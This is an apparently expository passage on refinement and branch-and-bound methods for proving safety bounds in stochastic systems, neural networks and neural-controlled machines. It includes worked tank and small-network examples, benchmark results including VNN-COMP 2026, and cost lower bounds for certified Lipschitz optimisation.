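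Dutreix and Coogan (2019), in *Specification-guided Verification and Abstraction Refinement of Mixed Monotone Stochastic Systems*, start with a crude partition into rectangular cells and compute both bounds for each. They then compare the system's best-case and worst-case paths, and split the cells with the most potential to reduce the uncertainty. Earlier guided methods used only single steps from each cell, which can miss a cell whose effect appears much later.

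Their method also looks for sets of cells in which the system can stay forever, because a range for the chance of harm per step that includes zero can give uninformative bounds over long runs. If that chance lies between 0 and 0.1 percent and the system runs without end, the bounds on eventual harm are 0 and 100 percent. Narrowing the range to between 0 and 0.0001 percent changes neither bound. The bounds tighten only when a split isolates states with no chance of harm.

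Computing the ranges can be slow because it generally requires searching each cell for extreme values. Dutreix and Coogan avoid this search for mixed monotone systems, which include many models of traffic networks and biological processes. In these systems, two corners of a cell are enough to bound the states reachable from it in one step. If the random disturbances have a suitable form, computing each range takes two integrals per dimension. The ranges are wider than necessary but sound.

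In *Abstraction-Refinement for Hierarchical Probabilistic Models*, Junges and Spaan (2022) use almost the same rule as the product of width and visits in the pump example. They study large models built from many similar subtasks, such as a protocol that sends a message repeatedly over a channel of varying quality. They begin with a range for each subtask's result instead of solving every subtask. They then prioritize groups of subtasks that have wide ranges and that the overall process visits often under the choices that currently look optimal. They spend no effort on subtasks that those choices never reach.

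In their introductory example, a channel delivers each packet with a probability p between 0.32 and about 0.78, and a transmission needs two successes, which takes 2/p time units on average. One transmission takes between 2.56 and 6.25 units on average, and the protocol, with three transmissions, takes between 7.68 and 18.75. Splitting the channel qualities into a poor group and a good group narrows the total to between 10.12 and 14.25. The exact value is about 12.3, and a check against a limit of 15 could stop after this one split. These bounds are on expected time, but the method also covers the probability of completing a series of tasks.

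Junges and Spaan compared their tool with solving every subtask. The table shows three of their test models, with times in seconds. The last three columns give the time until the lower bound reached 50, 90 or 95 percent of the upper bound.

| Model | Subtasks | Solving all | 50% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mail (size 10) | 173,857 | 552 | 8 | 21 | 48 |
| corr (11, 8, 200) | 624 | 689 | 51 | 313 | 568 |
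| netw (30, 50) | 9,801 | 23 | 8 | 33 | 46 |

On the mail model, the tool brought the bounds within 5 percent of each other by analysing only 658 subtasks individually and bounding the rest in groups. On the network model, once the required accuracy reached 90 percent, refinement was slower than solving everything, because the tool spent most of its time repeatedly recalculating the overall model. The savings also depend on the restrictive assumption that the best way to do each subtask on its own is also best for the whole.

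Time can be split in the same way. In *CTMCs with Imprecisely Timed Observations*, Badings, Volk and colleagues (2024) consider a machine inspected at uncertain times, for example sometime in the first week of January. They look for the highest probability of failure, given what the inspectors saw, over all possible inspection times. Their method cuts each time window into pieces and builds an interval MDP in which choosing an inspection time is an action.

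Badings and colleagues find the choices that produce the upper bound and split only the pieces those choices reach. Halving every piece would instead double the number of states and actions in each round. On a small inventory model, 25 rounds with 555 splits in total brought the bounds to 8.25 and 8.71 percent, with most of the improvement in the first few rounds. Halving every piece 25 times would have produced over 33 million pieces from each original one, though this is a calculation, not a timed comparison. On a larger model with 576 states, the method completed only two rounds in 49 minutes and ended with bounds of 73 and 78 percent.

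Splitting time doesn't remove all of the looseness. The inspection time should be the same whatever condition the machine is in. Badings and colleagues know of no efficient way to enforce this, so their upper bound lets the inspection time depend on the machine's hidden condition. This is the same kind of missing link as in the tank.

### Probabilities and neural policies

The earlier version of the neural-policy method ignored the probability that a block falls, which is sound but can give a very loose bound. The 2026 version by Vinzent and colleagues includes this probability. The loop finds the adversary and starting group with the highest probability of harm in the grouped model, then collects paths to harm, most likely first. It checks whether the paths are possible when the network is ignored, which takes less computation, and only then whether the network would choose those actions.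 The paths must also share a starting state. If any of these checks fails, the loop adds predicates that address the failure.

The experiments covered 32 combinations of puzzle and policy, under the same time and memory limits as before. The goal was to bring the bounds within 5 percentage points of each other. The method did this in 16 cases and brought the bounds within 30 points in 5 more. The general-purpose probabilistic model checkers tested solved only one case between them. The successful tool took 180 seconds on it, while the new method took less than 80.

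In ten of the 16 completed cases, the probability of harm from the worst starting state was at least 95 percent. The lowest upper bound in the whole set was 19 percent, for a policy whose lower bound was 17 percent, so none of the experiments proved that a policy's risk was small. In ten of the unfinished cases, the lower bound was still 10 percent and the upper bound 100 percent when the resources ran out.

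The number of paths was a frequent bottleneck. In eight cases, the loop collected more than 10,000 paths, and six of those cases ran out of time or memory. If no path has a probability above one in a million, the loop needs at least 50,000 paths to reach a limit of 5 percent. Vinzent and colleagues suggest more compact descriptions of path sets as future work.

For some policies, checking took longer when the limit was close to the true risk. For a policy whose worst-case risk is between 27 and 28 percent, checking a limit of 30 percent took 805 seconds, while checking limits of 10 and 50 percent took 399 seconds each. For another policy, checking took about two hours at every limit.

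### Narrower ranges can give a worse bound

All these methods refine cells to tighten bounds, but D'Argenio and colleagues found an example in which smaller cells don't give tighter bounds. Their models contain random timers, such as those for component failures and repairs. The check divides each timer's range into pieces and keeps the exact probability of each piece, but assumes the worst-case value within it. They prove that the resulting upper bound is sound however the range is divided.

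In the example, timer x rings at a random time between 3 and 4, timer y rings at a random time between 0 and 4, and harm occurs if x rings first. Harm therefore requires y to ring between 3 and 4, which has probability 1/4, and then to ring after x, which has probability 1/2 in that case. The true probability of harm is 1/8, or 12.5 percent.

If the check keeps x's range whole, x could win whenever y's piece reaches as far as 3. The upper bound is therefore the total probability of the pieces of y that do:

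- With one cut at 2, the piece from 2 to 4 reaches 3, and the bound is 50 percent.
- With cuts at 1 and 3, the pieces from 1 to 3 and from 3 to 4 both reach 3, and the bound is 75 percent.

No piece in the second case is wider than those in the first, yet the bound is worse. The second example depends on a piece that ends exactly at 3, but the bound can worsen without one. Cuts at 1.5 and 3.2 make every piece narrower than in the first case, and the bound is still worse, at 62.5 percent. This happens because the new cuts replaced the old one at 2, so a dangerous piece now includes harmless values below 2.

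This can happen in practice because the prototype cuts each range into pieces of equal probability. The bound is 33 percent with three pieces for y and 40 percent with five.

D'Argenio and colleagues suspect that the bound would never get worse if refinement only added cuts and never removed any. This is true in this race, since splitting a piece that stops short of 3 can't produce one that reaches it. They haven't proved it in general, or that the error disappears as the pieces shrink to nothing. With the time-splitting method of Badings and colleagues, the bound can't get worse, because each new piece lies inside an old one.

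A rising bound slows a refinement loop that does move its cuts, but it doesn't make the check unsafe. Each bound is sound on its own, so the loop can keep the lowest one it has found, as the algorithm of Vinzent and colleagues does. However, a loop that stops when a round brings no improvement may reject an action that one more round would have cleared.

A loop can also keep refining the wrong timer forever. In this example, the bound stays at or above 25 percent as long as x's range is whole, no matter how finely the check splits y's range. The action is safe under a limit of 20 percent, but proving this requires splitting x's range.

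D'Argenio and colleagues' experiments also show how much a model grows when everything is cut equally finely. On a small model with two timers and a true worst-case probability of 75 percent, making the pieces five times narrower reduced the error from 2.5 percentage points to 0.5 but increased the number of states from 3,589 to 82,657. For a queue with room for 100 jobs, ten pieces per timer gave a model of 2.2 million states. After 95 seconds, the bounds on the probability they were computing were 0 and 97.9 percent.

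## Splitting a region into pieces: branch and bound

Branch and bound splits a region only where the bound fails, instead of dividing all of it into equal pieces. Ailsa Land and Alison Doig introduced the method in 1960 for optimisation problems with whole-number variables, and the strongest tools for checking neural networks now rely on it. Unlike the refinement loop, it doesn't need a path to harm, only a region of possible values and a way to bound the harm over any piece of it.

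### The algorithm

The procedure keeps a list of cells, which at first contains only the whole region.

1. Take a cell from the list and compute a sound upper bound on the harm within it. If the bound is within the limit, discard the cell.
2. Otherwise, calculate the exact harm at one or more points in the cell. If any of them breaks the limit, the verdict is *shown unsafe* and the procedure stops.
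3. Otherwise, cut the cell into pieces that together cover it, add them to the list and return to step 1.

If the list becomes empty, the verdict is *proved safe*. If time runs out first, the action stays undecided.

The choice of where to cut can't make the procedure pass an unsafe action. Every possible case starts in the first cell and is still in at least one piece after each cut. The procedure discards a piece only if a sound bound on every case in it is within the limit, so if the list is empty, every case is within the limit. The pieces may overlap, as long as they leave no gaps.

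A bad cut wastes time. Suppose the check on the water tank also tracks the water's temperature, which has no effect on the level. Halving the temperature range gives two cells, each still with a bound of 100 centimetres. After three rounds of halving, the check has eight copies of the original problem. If it never cuts the pressure range, it never finishes.

### The tank, cell by cell

Take a cell of pressures that starts at a and has width w. Within it, the starting level is at most 40 + 20(a + w), the inflow is at most 3 + 2(a + w) and the outflow is at least 1 + 2a. The bound on the final level after ten minutes is therefore

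60 + 20a + 40w centimetres.

For the whole range, with a = 0 and w = 1, this gives the familiar 100. With a limit of 81 centimetres, repeated halving goes as follows:

| Pressures in the cell | Bound (cm) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 100 | Cut |
| 0 to 0.5 | 80 | Discarded |
| 0.5 to 1 | 90 | Cut |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 80 | Discarded |
| 0.75 to 1 | 85 | Cut |
| 0.75 to 0.875 | 80 | Discarded |
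| 0.875 to 1 | 82.5 | Cut |
| 0.875 to 0.9375 | 80 | Discarded |
| 0.9375 to 1 | 81.25 | Cut |
| 0.9375 to 0.96875 | 80 | Discarded |
| 0.96875 to 1 | 80.625 | Discarded |

The proof requires 11 bounds and ends with six cells. After the first cut, the lower half of the range needs no more splitting, and each later cut falls closer to the dangerous end.

Uniform halving must continue until the worst cell passes. That cell's bound is 80 + 20w, where w is the cell width, so a limit of 81 requires w to be at most 1/20. Halving first achieves this at 1/32. Sixteen of the resulting 32 cells cover the lower half of the range, where one cell was enough.

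| Limit (cm) | Margin (cm) | Cells with branch and bound | Cells with uniform halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 81 | 1 | 6 | 32 |
| 80.25 | 0.25 | 8 | 128 |

Reducing the margin from 1 centimetre to a quarter of a centimetre adds two cells to the first column and multiplies the other by four. The first column grows slowly because only cells near s = 1 come close to the limit. With more uncertain quantities, the count can grow much faster.

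If the limit were 79 centimetres, the action would be unsafe, and step 2 would have to find a pressure above 0.95. Suppose the check tests the midpoint of each cell and always takes the cell with the highest bound next. The first four midpoints give levels of 70, 75, 77.5 and 78.75 centimetres. The fifth, at a pressure of 0.96875, gives 79.375, which exceeds the limit, so the search ends. The order of the cells matters here because the check can stop at the first violation. When an action is safe, every cell has to pass, so the order makes no difference.

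### Linear bounds for a neural network

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant and applies a simple function to the result. In most of the networks discussed here, that function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. A neuron is "on" when the input to its ReLU is positive and "off" when it is negative.

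A typical question is whether a network that labels images gives the same label to every image that differs only slightly, pixel by pixel, from a given one, a property called local robustness. The region is the set of such images, and the "harm" is the amount by which some wrong label outscores the right one.

Bounding each neuron's output separately drops the links between neurons, as the crude calculation did for the tank. Linear bounds keep part of them. If a neuron's input z lies between l and u, with l below 0 and u above it, then

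αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

If the neuron is on throughout the region, its output is exactly z, and if it is off throughout, its output is exactly 0. Only neurons that could be on or off, called unstable, add error.

A verifier finds an upper bound on the output by working backwards through the network. Layer by layer, it replaces each neuron that raises the output with its upper line and each neuron that lowers the output with its lower line, until it has a linear function of the network's inputs. It can then maximize this function over a box without search, by setting each input to whichever end of its range gives the higher value.

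Swisa and Katz (2025), in *Learning to Split*, use a network small enough to do this by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ between −1 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 1, and two neurons:

A = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), B = ReLU(2x₁), output y = A − B.

Suppose that y measures harm and the limit is 0.4. The true maximum of y is 0. If x₁ is negative, both neurons are off, and otherwise B equals 2x₁ while A is at most x₁. Bounding the neurons separately gives A ≤ 1 and B ≥ 0, so y ≤ 1. For the linear bounds, A's input lies between −2 and 1, so A ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/3. With α = 1/6, B ≥ x₁/3. Subtracting gives

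y ≤ (2 − x₂)/3 ≤ 0.67.

The terms in x₁ cancel, as the pressure did in the tank. For real networks, verifiers find good slopes by improving them gradually, which graphics processors do quickly. Here, α = 1/6 gives the tightest bound, 0.67, which is still above the limit, so the verifier has to split the region.

Bounds that treat one neuron at a time cannot pass a limit known as the convex relaxation barrier, whatever slopes are chosen. Joint bounds on several neurons can pass it, but computing them for every neuron takes too long. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) compute joint bounds only for a small set of neurons, chosen with the same rules that verifiers use to pick splits. The verifier Marabou with this addition solved 49 percent more problems than Marabou alone, with 17 percent less running time. The tests covered only local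 robustness, for fully connected networks that recognise handwritten digits.

### Splitting inputs or neurons

A verifier can split an input's range, as the check did with pressure, or split an unstable neuron into two cases, on and off. The neuron's output is exactly linear in each case, so its error disappears.

In the small network, splitting A finishes the proof. If A is off, y is −B, which is at most 0. If A is on, A equals x₁ − x₂, and with α = 1/2 the lower line for B is x₁, so y ≤ −x₂ ≤ 0.

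Splitting B first takes longer. If B is off, x₁ is at most 0, so A is off too and y is 0. If B is on, x₁ lies between 0 and 1, and the best linear bound on y is 0.5. That is above the limit, so this half needs another split. In this network, cutting the input x₁ at 0 has the same effect as splitting B.

Which neuron is better to split depends on the question. Swisa and Katz ask whether y can fall to −0.5 or lower. Splitting B is more useful here because y is 0 throughout B's off case, so the verifier can discard half the region at once, whereas splitting A lets it discard nothing.

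Cutting inputs works well when there are few of them. The ACAS Xu networks, a standard test case, were designed to advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons but only five inputs. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and halving each once would produce 2³⁰⁷² cells. For networks with that many inputs, verifiers usually split neurons instead.

Splitting neurons is also guaranteed to finish, because a network with N ReLU neurons has at most 2ᴺ combinations of on and off. Once a piece fixes every neuron as on or off, the network is a single linear function there. A solver can then settle the piece exactly even if there is no margin, whereas halving the tank's pressure range could go on forever. In practice there are far too many combinations to check them all, and the problem is NP-complete.

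### What one split reveals about the rest

Fixing a neuron also constrains the inputs. If A is on, for example, x₁ is at least x₂. Ordinary linear bounds don't use this constraint, because they still range over the whole box of inputs. β-CROWN (Wang and colleagues, 2021) adds it through a multiplier, β.

In the small network, suppose A is on and the verifier needs a lower bound on B's input, 2x₁. Over the whole box, the lowest value is −2. But because A is on, x₁ − x₂ is at least 0, so for any β of at least 0, subtracting β(x₁ − x₂) from 2x₁ cannot raise it. The lowest value of 2x₁ − β(x₁ − x₂) over the box is therefore a sound lower bound on 2x₁. With β = 1, this bound is −1. With β = 2, the expression becomes 2x₂, which is never below 0. So whenever A is on, B is also on, and y is exactly −x₁ − x₂. A poor choice of β only loosens the bound, so the verifier can tune β together with the slopes.

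Facts such as "if A is on, B is on" hold everywhere in the region, so a verifier can store them. In *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, Davis and Wu (2026) use a quick, fairly loose calculation to try both cases of every unstable neuron before the search starts, and record which neurons each case forces on or off. If a later combination of cases contradicts these records, the verifier drops the piece without computing a bound for it. The records also shorten "cuts", combinations of cases that the verifier has ruled out in one part of the search and can exclude everywhere else. Davis and Wu added the technique to two leading verifiers, which then proved up to 34 percent more problems safe.

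### Choosing the next neuron

Trying every split before choosing one would take too long, so verifiers choose using quick estimates. One common rule, BaBSR, estimates how much each neuron's error contributes to the bound on the output. Polarity ranks neurons higher when their input range is more balanced around 0. Pseudo-impact tracks how much splitting each neuron has helped so far.

Swisa and Katz instead trained a program to choose the splits, using reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalises a program for the results of its decisions. The penalty after each split is the number of further splits that followed, divided by the largest number that could have followed. The program first learned to imitate the existing rules and then practised on its own. Training took about two hours and used about 5 percent of the problems. The table shows the results on safety properties of the ACAS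 Xu networks, with a limit of one hour per problem. The averages count each unsolved problem as an hour.

| Rule | Solved, out of 170 | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | 147 | 693 seconds |
| BaBSR | 145 | 776 seconds |
| Polarity | 143 | 771 seconds |
| Pseudo-impact | 107 | 1,347 seconds |

The learned rule did only slightly better than the two best fixed rules, but pseudo-impact did much worse than either, so the choice of rule matters. In a second test, on almost 3,000 local robustness questions about a single ACAS Xu network, the learned rule left 122 unsolved and the best fixed rule left 144. In both tests, the program had trained on problems from the same set as the test problems. Swisa and Katz leave open whether a learned rule would work as well on other networks.

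Branch and bound can also save time by skipping some of the bounds. The standard method computes a bound after every split, although most of these bounds fail and lead only to another split. The bound usually improves as splits are added, until it passes. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this point the verdict boundary and search for it directly. Their method splits several neurons at once, checks the bound and uses its rate of improvement to predict how many splits are needed. It then moves back or forward through the splits until it finds the first piece that passes.

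The method can skip steps and still cover the whole region. Suppose it jumps to the piece where A is on, B is off and a third neuron C is on, and that piece passes. It then adds three pieces to the list: A off; A on and B on; and A on, B off and C off. Together, the four pieces cover every case.

The prediction relies on bounds improving steadily, but a bound can get worse when a verifier readjusts its slopes after a split. In records from α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, Ren and colleagues found that the bound never got worse along 97 to 99 percent of the search paths for four of their five networks, and along 72 percent for the fifth. A worse bound slows the search but doesn't affect soundness.

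They compared the tools on 500 problems with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. Their method took 17 to 29 percent less time than α,β-CROWN on average, depending on the network, but 17 percent longer in the worst case. It solved 385 problems and α,β-CROWN solved 371. A third tool, Oliva, steers its search towards likely violations. It found 44 violations, while the other two found 12 and 7, but it proved far fewer networks safe. A search that prioritizes violations can therefore do well on different problems from one that prioritizes proofs.

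### The 2026 verification competition

Since 2020, an annual competition has compared verifiers on the same problems, using rented computers of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. The main track had 3,373 problems on 467 networks, which ranged from about a hundred parameters to 138 million. Whoever proposed a set of problems also set its time limits. These were 20 seconds per problem for a classifier of sentences, 100 seconds for several image classifiers, 116 seconds for ACAS Xu and an average of 20 minutes for the largest network.

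Thirteen tools took part. The table shows the four that solved the most problems and a simple baseline called SuperSimple. The last column includes claimed violations for which the tool gave no valid example.

| Tool | Proved safe | Violations found | Share of all problems solved | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 94% | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92% | 0 |
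| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 78% | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 46% | 14 |

SuperSimple looks for a violation, computes linear bounds once for the whole region, and gives up if they fail, without ever splitting the region. It found almost as many violations as the winner but little more than a quarter as many proofs, so most of the winner's proofs needed more than a single round of bounds. Splitting doesn't account for the whole difference, because the winner also uses other techniques and, unlike SuperSimple, had a graphics processor. The problems were also harder than average, because for several sets of images the proposers had removed the questions that simple linear bounds could answer.

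A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Some questions about the 138-million-parameter network involve changing only one pixel, which leaves far fewer neurons unstable than changing the whole image. One set of problems contains networks that its proposers had rewritten to have more unstable neurons while computing the same function, which makes the same question harder. The vision transformers in the competition, which use the architecture behind modern language models, had at most 76,000 parameters and labelled about 60 percent of ordinary test images correctly.

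Some networks remain hard to verify even when their developers train them to be easy to verify. Before the competition, one of its organisers ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 questions about six such image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question. It timed out on 2,994 questions, or 5 percent. For one network, the share was 14 percent.

The method itself is sound, so the incorrect answers come from errors in the programs. The tool Agate gave 955 of them, and its developer traced many to a last-minute bug that corrupted its examples of violations. Under the rules, a correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150.

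### When a network controls a machine

Most of these problems concern a single decision by a network, whereas a controller makes a sequence of them. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) applies branch and bound to systems run by neural network controllers, including systems with nonlinear physics. Its tool, CLIPPER, treats a whole run of up to 50 steps as one calculation. At each step, the network takes the machine's state as input and chooses a control, and the physics determines the next state from the two.

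Linear bounds can handle the network, but the physics may contain terms they can't handle directly, such as speed multiplied by the cosine of the heading. CLIPPER encloses each of these terms between an upper and a lower surface, which it calculates on a grid of points. It then replaces the two surfaces with linear functions, one on or above the upper surface and one on or below the lower. This lets linear bounds run through the whole chain of network and physics.

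When a bound fails, CLIPPER can split either a neuron in any step's copy of the controller or the machine's state at any step. For example, it can treat headings above and below 30 degrees after the fifteenth step as separate cases. This narrows the range that the physics terms and the controller have to cover at that step. To choose a split, CLIPPER estimates how strongly the final bound depends on each candidate. If a cut falls between two grid points, CLIPPER rounds outwards, so neighbouring pieces overlap slightly.

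CLIPPER also varies its precision over time. By default, it encloses the possible states after each step in a box and starts the next step from that box. This is fast, but it loses the links between the state variables. CLIPPER switches to slower bounds only at steps where the safety check fails with the box. These bounds trace the state back to the start of the run and keep those links.

Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 standard problems. Random sampling indicated that the specifications for four of them don't hold, and on those four they compared how quickly and tightly each tool enclosed the possible states. CLIPPER proved six of the other eight. The table compares CLIPPER on some of those eight with CORA, the strongest rival, and with OvertPoly, an earlier tool that encloses the physics in the same way but uses a general-purpose solver.

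| Problem | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | OvertPoly | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 s | 12 s | 60 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79 s | 3,941 s | 13 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 s | Not supported | Undecided |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 30 | 865 s | Not supported | 265 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | Undecided | Not supported | Undecided |

None of the tools completed a proof for the quadrotor or for a spacecraft docking problem, which has only four state variables and 40 steps. All the proofs are for discrete-time models, so they don't cover what a real machine does between time steps.

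Allowing CLIPPER to split states at any step, instead of only the initial state, made its final set of possible states 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller with the same limit of 96 pieces. The calculation took 15 to 25 percent longer.

The boxes are CLIPPER's main weakness. The smallest upright box around a square turned by 45 degrees has twice the square's area, so when a vehicle turns, each new box adds states that the vehicle can't reach. CORA uses shapes that can turn with the vehicle. Akinwande and colleagues think this is probably why CORA was faster on the unicycle and navigation problems, where CLIPPER needed more splitting to compensate for its boxes.

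## How much has to be refined

Branch and bound proved the water tank safe with six cells, while uniform halving needed 32. But neither CLIPPER nor competing methods could finish a proof for a quadrotor with 12 state variables. The number of cells a proof needs depends mostly on how many uncertain quantities there are and how much of the region comes close to the limit, two factors that can be combined in a single integral.

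### The cost integral

Let f(x) be the harm when the uncertain quantities take the values x, and let T be the limit. Suppose that f changes by at most L per unit of distance. Mathematicians call L a Lipschitz constant. If a check calculates f at the centre x of a cell with radius r, the harm anywhere in the cell is at most f(x) + Lr. The cell passes if this is no more than T, so its radius can be as large as

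r = (T − f(x)) / L.

With d uncertain quantities, the volume of a cell is proportional to rᵈ. The number of cells per unit of volume near x is therefore proportional to 1/rᵈ, and adding this up over the region gives

number of cells ∝ ∫ (L / (T − f(x)))ᵈ dx.

Where the harm is far below the limit, a few large cells are enough. Closer to the limit, the cells have to be smaller in every direction. Halving the distance to the limit doubles the number of cells needed to fill the same volume if there is one uncertain quantity, and multiplies it by 1,024 if there are ten.

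The tank's check doesn't use a Lipschitz constant, but the same reasoning applies because its bound exceeds the true worst level in a cell of width w by 20w. With L = 20, d = 1 and f(s) = 60 + 20s, the integral is ln((T − 60)/(T − 80)), which gives 1.6, 3.0 and 4.4 for limits T of 85, 81 and 80.25 centimetres. Branch and bound used 3, 6 and 8 cells, a little under twice the integral each time.

### A flat tank

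Now suppose the water always starts at 60 centimetres instead of 40 + 20s. Inflow and outflow still depend on the pressure as before, so the final level is

60 + 10 × [(3 + 2s) − (1 + 2s)] = 80

for every pressure s. The worst case is the same as in the original tank, and so is the margin for any given limit. But the check that bounds each quantity separately now gives 80 + 20w for every cell of width w, wherever the cell lies. In the original tank, only the worst cell had a bound this high. With a limit of 81, every cell now has to be as narrow as 1/32. All 32 cells are necessary.

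| Limit (cm) | Margin (cm) | Cells, original tank | Cells, flat tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 81 | 1 | 6 | 32 |
| 80.25 | 0.25 | 8 | 128 |

The integral for the flat tank is 20 divided by the margin, which gives 4, 20 and 80. Halving can only produce powers of two, so 20 rounds up to 32 and 80 rounds up to 128.

Branch and bound has no advantage here, because every pressure is equally close to the limit and no cell passes early. It does slightly worse than a uniform grid, since it also computes bounds for the larger cells that fail. With a limit of 81 it computes 63 bounds, and with a limit of 80.25 it computes 255.

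Flat cases arise in ordinary engineering, because engineers add float valves, thermostats and other controllers so that the outcome doesn't depend on conditions nobody can measure. The better such a controller works, the less the harm varies with those conditions.

A better bound can still make refinement unnecessary. If the check keeps the link between inflow and outflow, its bound for the whole range is exactly 80, and the proof takes one cell.

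### A lower limit on the cost

Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*, showed that no way of choosing points can beat the integral by much if the algorithm learns about f only by evaluating it. Their setting suits slow simulations whose formulas nobody can analyse. One of their examples comes from nuclear engineering, where the simulation outputs a multiplication factor that rises with the hazard, and a safety authority may require a guarantee on its worst value.

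The algorithm evaluates f at one point after another. After each evaluation, it recommends a point and outputs an error certificate ξ. For every f with Lipschitz constant L, the maximum f* must exceed the value at the recommended point by at most ξ. The sample complexity at accuracy ε is the number of evaluations until ξ is at most ε.

Bachoc and colleagues proved that the lowest possible cost satisfies

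c × ∫ dx / (f* − f(x) + ε)ᵈ ≤ cost ≤ C × ∫ dx / (f* − f(x) + ε)ᵈ.

The upper bound comes from a version of branch and bound called c.DOO, which always splits the cell with the highest upper bound on the function. Its certificate is the difference between that cell's bound and the best value found so far. The lower bound holds for every certified algorithm. Pierre Hansen and colleagues proved the upper bound for one dimension in 1991 and left higher dimensions as an open problem.

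The theorem has several conditions:

- The algorithm knows L, and the steepest slope of f is strictly less than L.
- The region has no isolated points or infinitely sharp corners. More exactly, a fixed fraction of every small ball centred in the region must lie inside it.
- Evaluations are exact.
- The factor c is not quite constant. It shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/log(1/ε) as ε gets smaller, and it contains the factor (1 − S/L)ᵈ, where S is the steepest slope of f.

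The safety check corresponds to setting the accuracy equal to the margin, ε = T − f*. The denominator f* − f(x) + ε then becomes T − f(x), which gives the integral from before, with the factor Lᵈ absorbed into c and C. The lower bound also carries over, because anyone who has proved that f never exceeds T needs only one more evaluation, at the highest point, to have a certificate with accuracy T − f*. So a proof based on evaluations alone can use at most one evaluation fewer than the theorem's lower bound.

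The lower bound is weak in high dimensions because the proof gives it a factor of less than 2⁻⁷ per dimension. With ten dimensions and a moderate margin, the guaranteed minimum can fall below one evaluation. The theorem describes how the number of evaluations grows as the margin shrinks in a fixed dimension, but it doesn't give usable counts for a particular problem.

### Finding the worst case and proving it

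The proof of the lower bound changes f in a place the algorithm hasn't evaluated. Suppose an algorithm has evaluated f at n points, and the part of the region where f is close to its maximum has room for more than n separate balls of a suitable size. Then at least one ball, and in the proof at least two, contains no evaluated point. Adding a small, shallow cone to f inside an empty ball gives a new function that still respects L. The algorithm would have received the same values from the new function and made the same recommendation, although the true maximum is higher. So it can't yet certify the smaller error.

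A flatter function makes it easier to find a point close to the maximum but harder to prove that no better point exists. A constant function is the extreme case. Bachoc and colleagues point out that a single evaluation finds its maximum, since every point is a maximum. Certifying that maximum to within ε still takes about (L/ε)ᵈ evaluations, because only a grid with spacing of about ε/L can rule out a bump of height ε.

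It doesn't help if the algorithm's designer knows f exactly and chooses the points accordingly, because the certificate has to be valid for every function that fits the observed values, not only f.

The argument fails in one case, when L exactly equals the steepest slope and leaves no room for a bump. Take f(x) = L × |x| on a ball of radius 1 in two or more dimensions. An evaluation at the centre gives 0, so f can't exceed L anywhere. A second evaluation at the edge gives exactly L, which proves that L is the maximum. In one dimension, the lower bound holds even in this case. Bachoc and colleagues regard the exception as a curiosity, since people who don't know a function rarely know its exact steepest slope.

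Ordinary optimisation software also finds good solutions more easily than it proves them optimal. Puranik and Sahinidis (2017), in *Domain reduction techniques for global NLP and MINLP optimization*, tested BARON, a branch-and-bound solver, with and without the techniques it uses to shrink the ranges of variables. Without them, BARON still found optimal or near-optimal solutions to problems with continuous variables, but its bounds were too weak to prove that nothing better existed.

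Noise further increases the number of evaluations needed. *Certificate-Guided Pruning for Stochastic Lipschitz Optimization* (2026) extends certificates to noisy evaluations, a problem Bachoc and colleagues had left open. Its hard case is again a flat function with one cone-shaped bump hidden in a randomly chosen cell. One noisy reading isn't enough to tell a low bump from a random fluctuation. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the bump has a height of 0.01, each cell needs on the order of 10,000 readings.

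All these lower bounds apply to methods that only evaluate f. A check that uses the model's equations can do better, as the flat tank shows. Interpolants, predicates and linear bounds for neural networks all use the model's structure, and the integral describes the refinement that remains after they are applied.

### Ten uncertain quantities

The shape of f near its maximum can greatly change how much refinement is needed. As an example, suppose there are ten uncertain quantities, each ranging over an interval of length 1, with L = 1 and a margin of 0.01. Constant factors are left out at first.

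If f is flat, every cell has a width of about 0.01. Filling the region takes 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ cells.

If f has a smooth peak, it falls away from its maximum roughly as the square of the distance. Within a distance of 0.1 of the peak, f has dropped by at most 0.01, so the cells there still need a width of about 0.01. This neighbourhood fills about 0.1¹⁰ of the region, so it needs 10²⁰ × 10⁻¹⁰ = 10¹⁰ cells. Farther out, the volume of each cell grows faster with distance than the volume to be filled, so most of the cells are near the peak.

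If f has a sharp peak, it falls in proportion to distance from the peak, like a cone, so a cell twice as far away can be twice as wide. If we divide the region into shells, each reaching twice as far from the peak as the one inside it, every shell needs about the same number of cells. About seven shells cover distances from 0.01 to 1.

| Shape of f | Margin 0.1 | Margin 0.01 | Margin 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
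| Flat | 10¹⁰ | 10²⁰ | 10³⁰ |
| Smooth peak | 10⁵ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁵ |
| Sharp peak | 2.3 × a constant | 4.6 × a constant | 6.9 × a constant |

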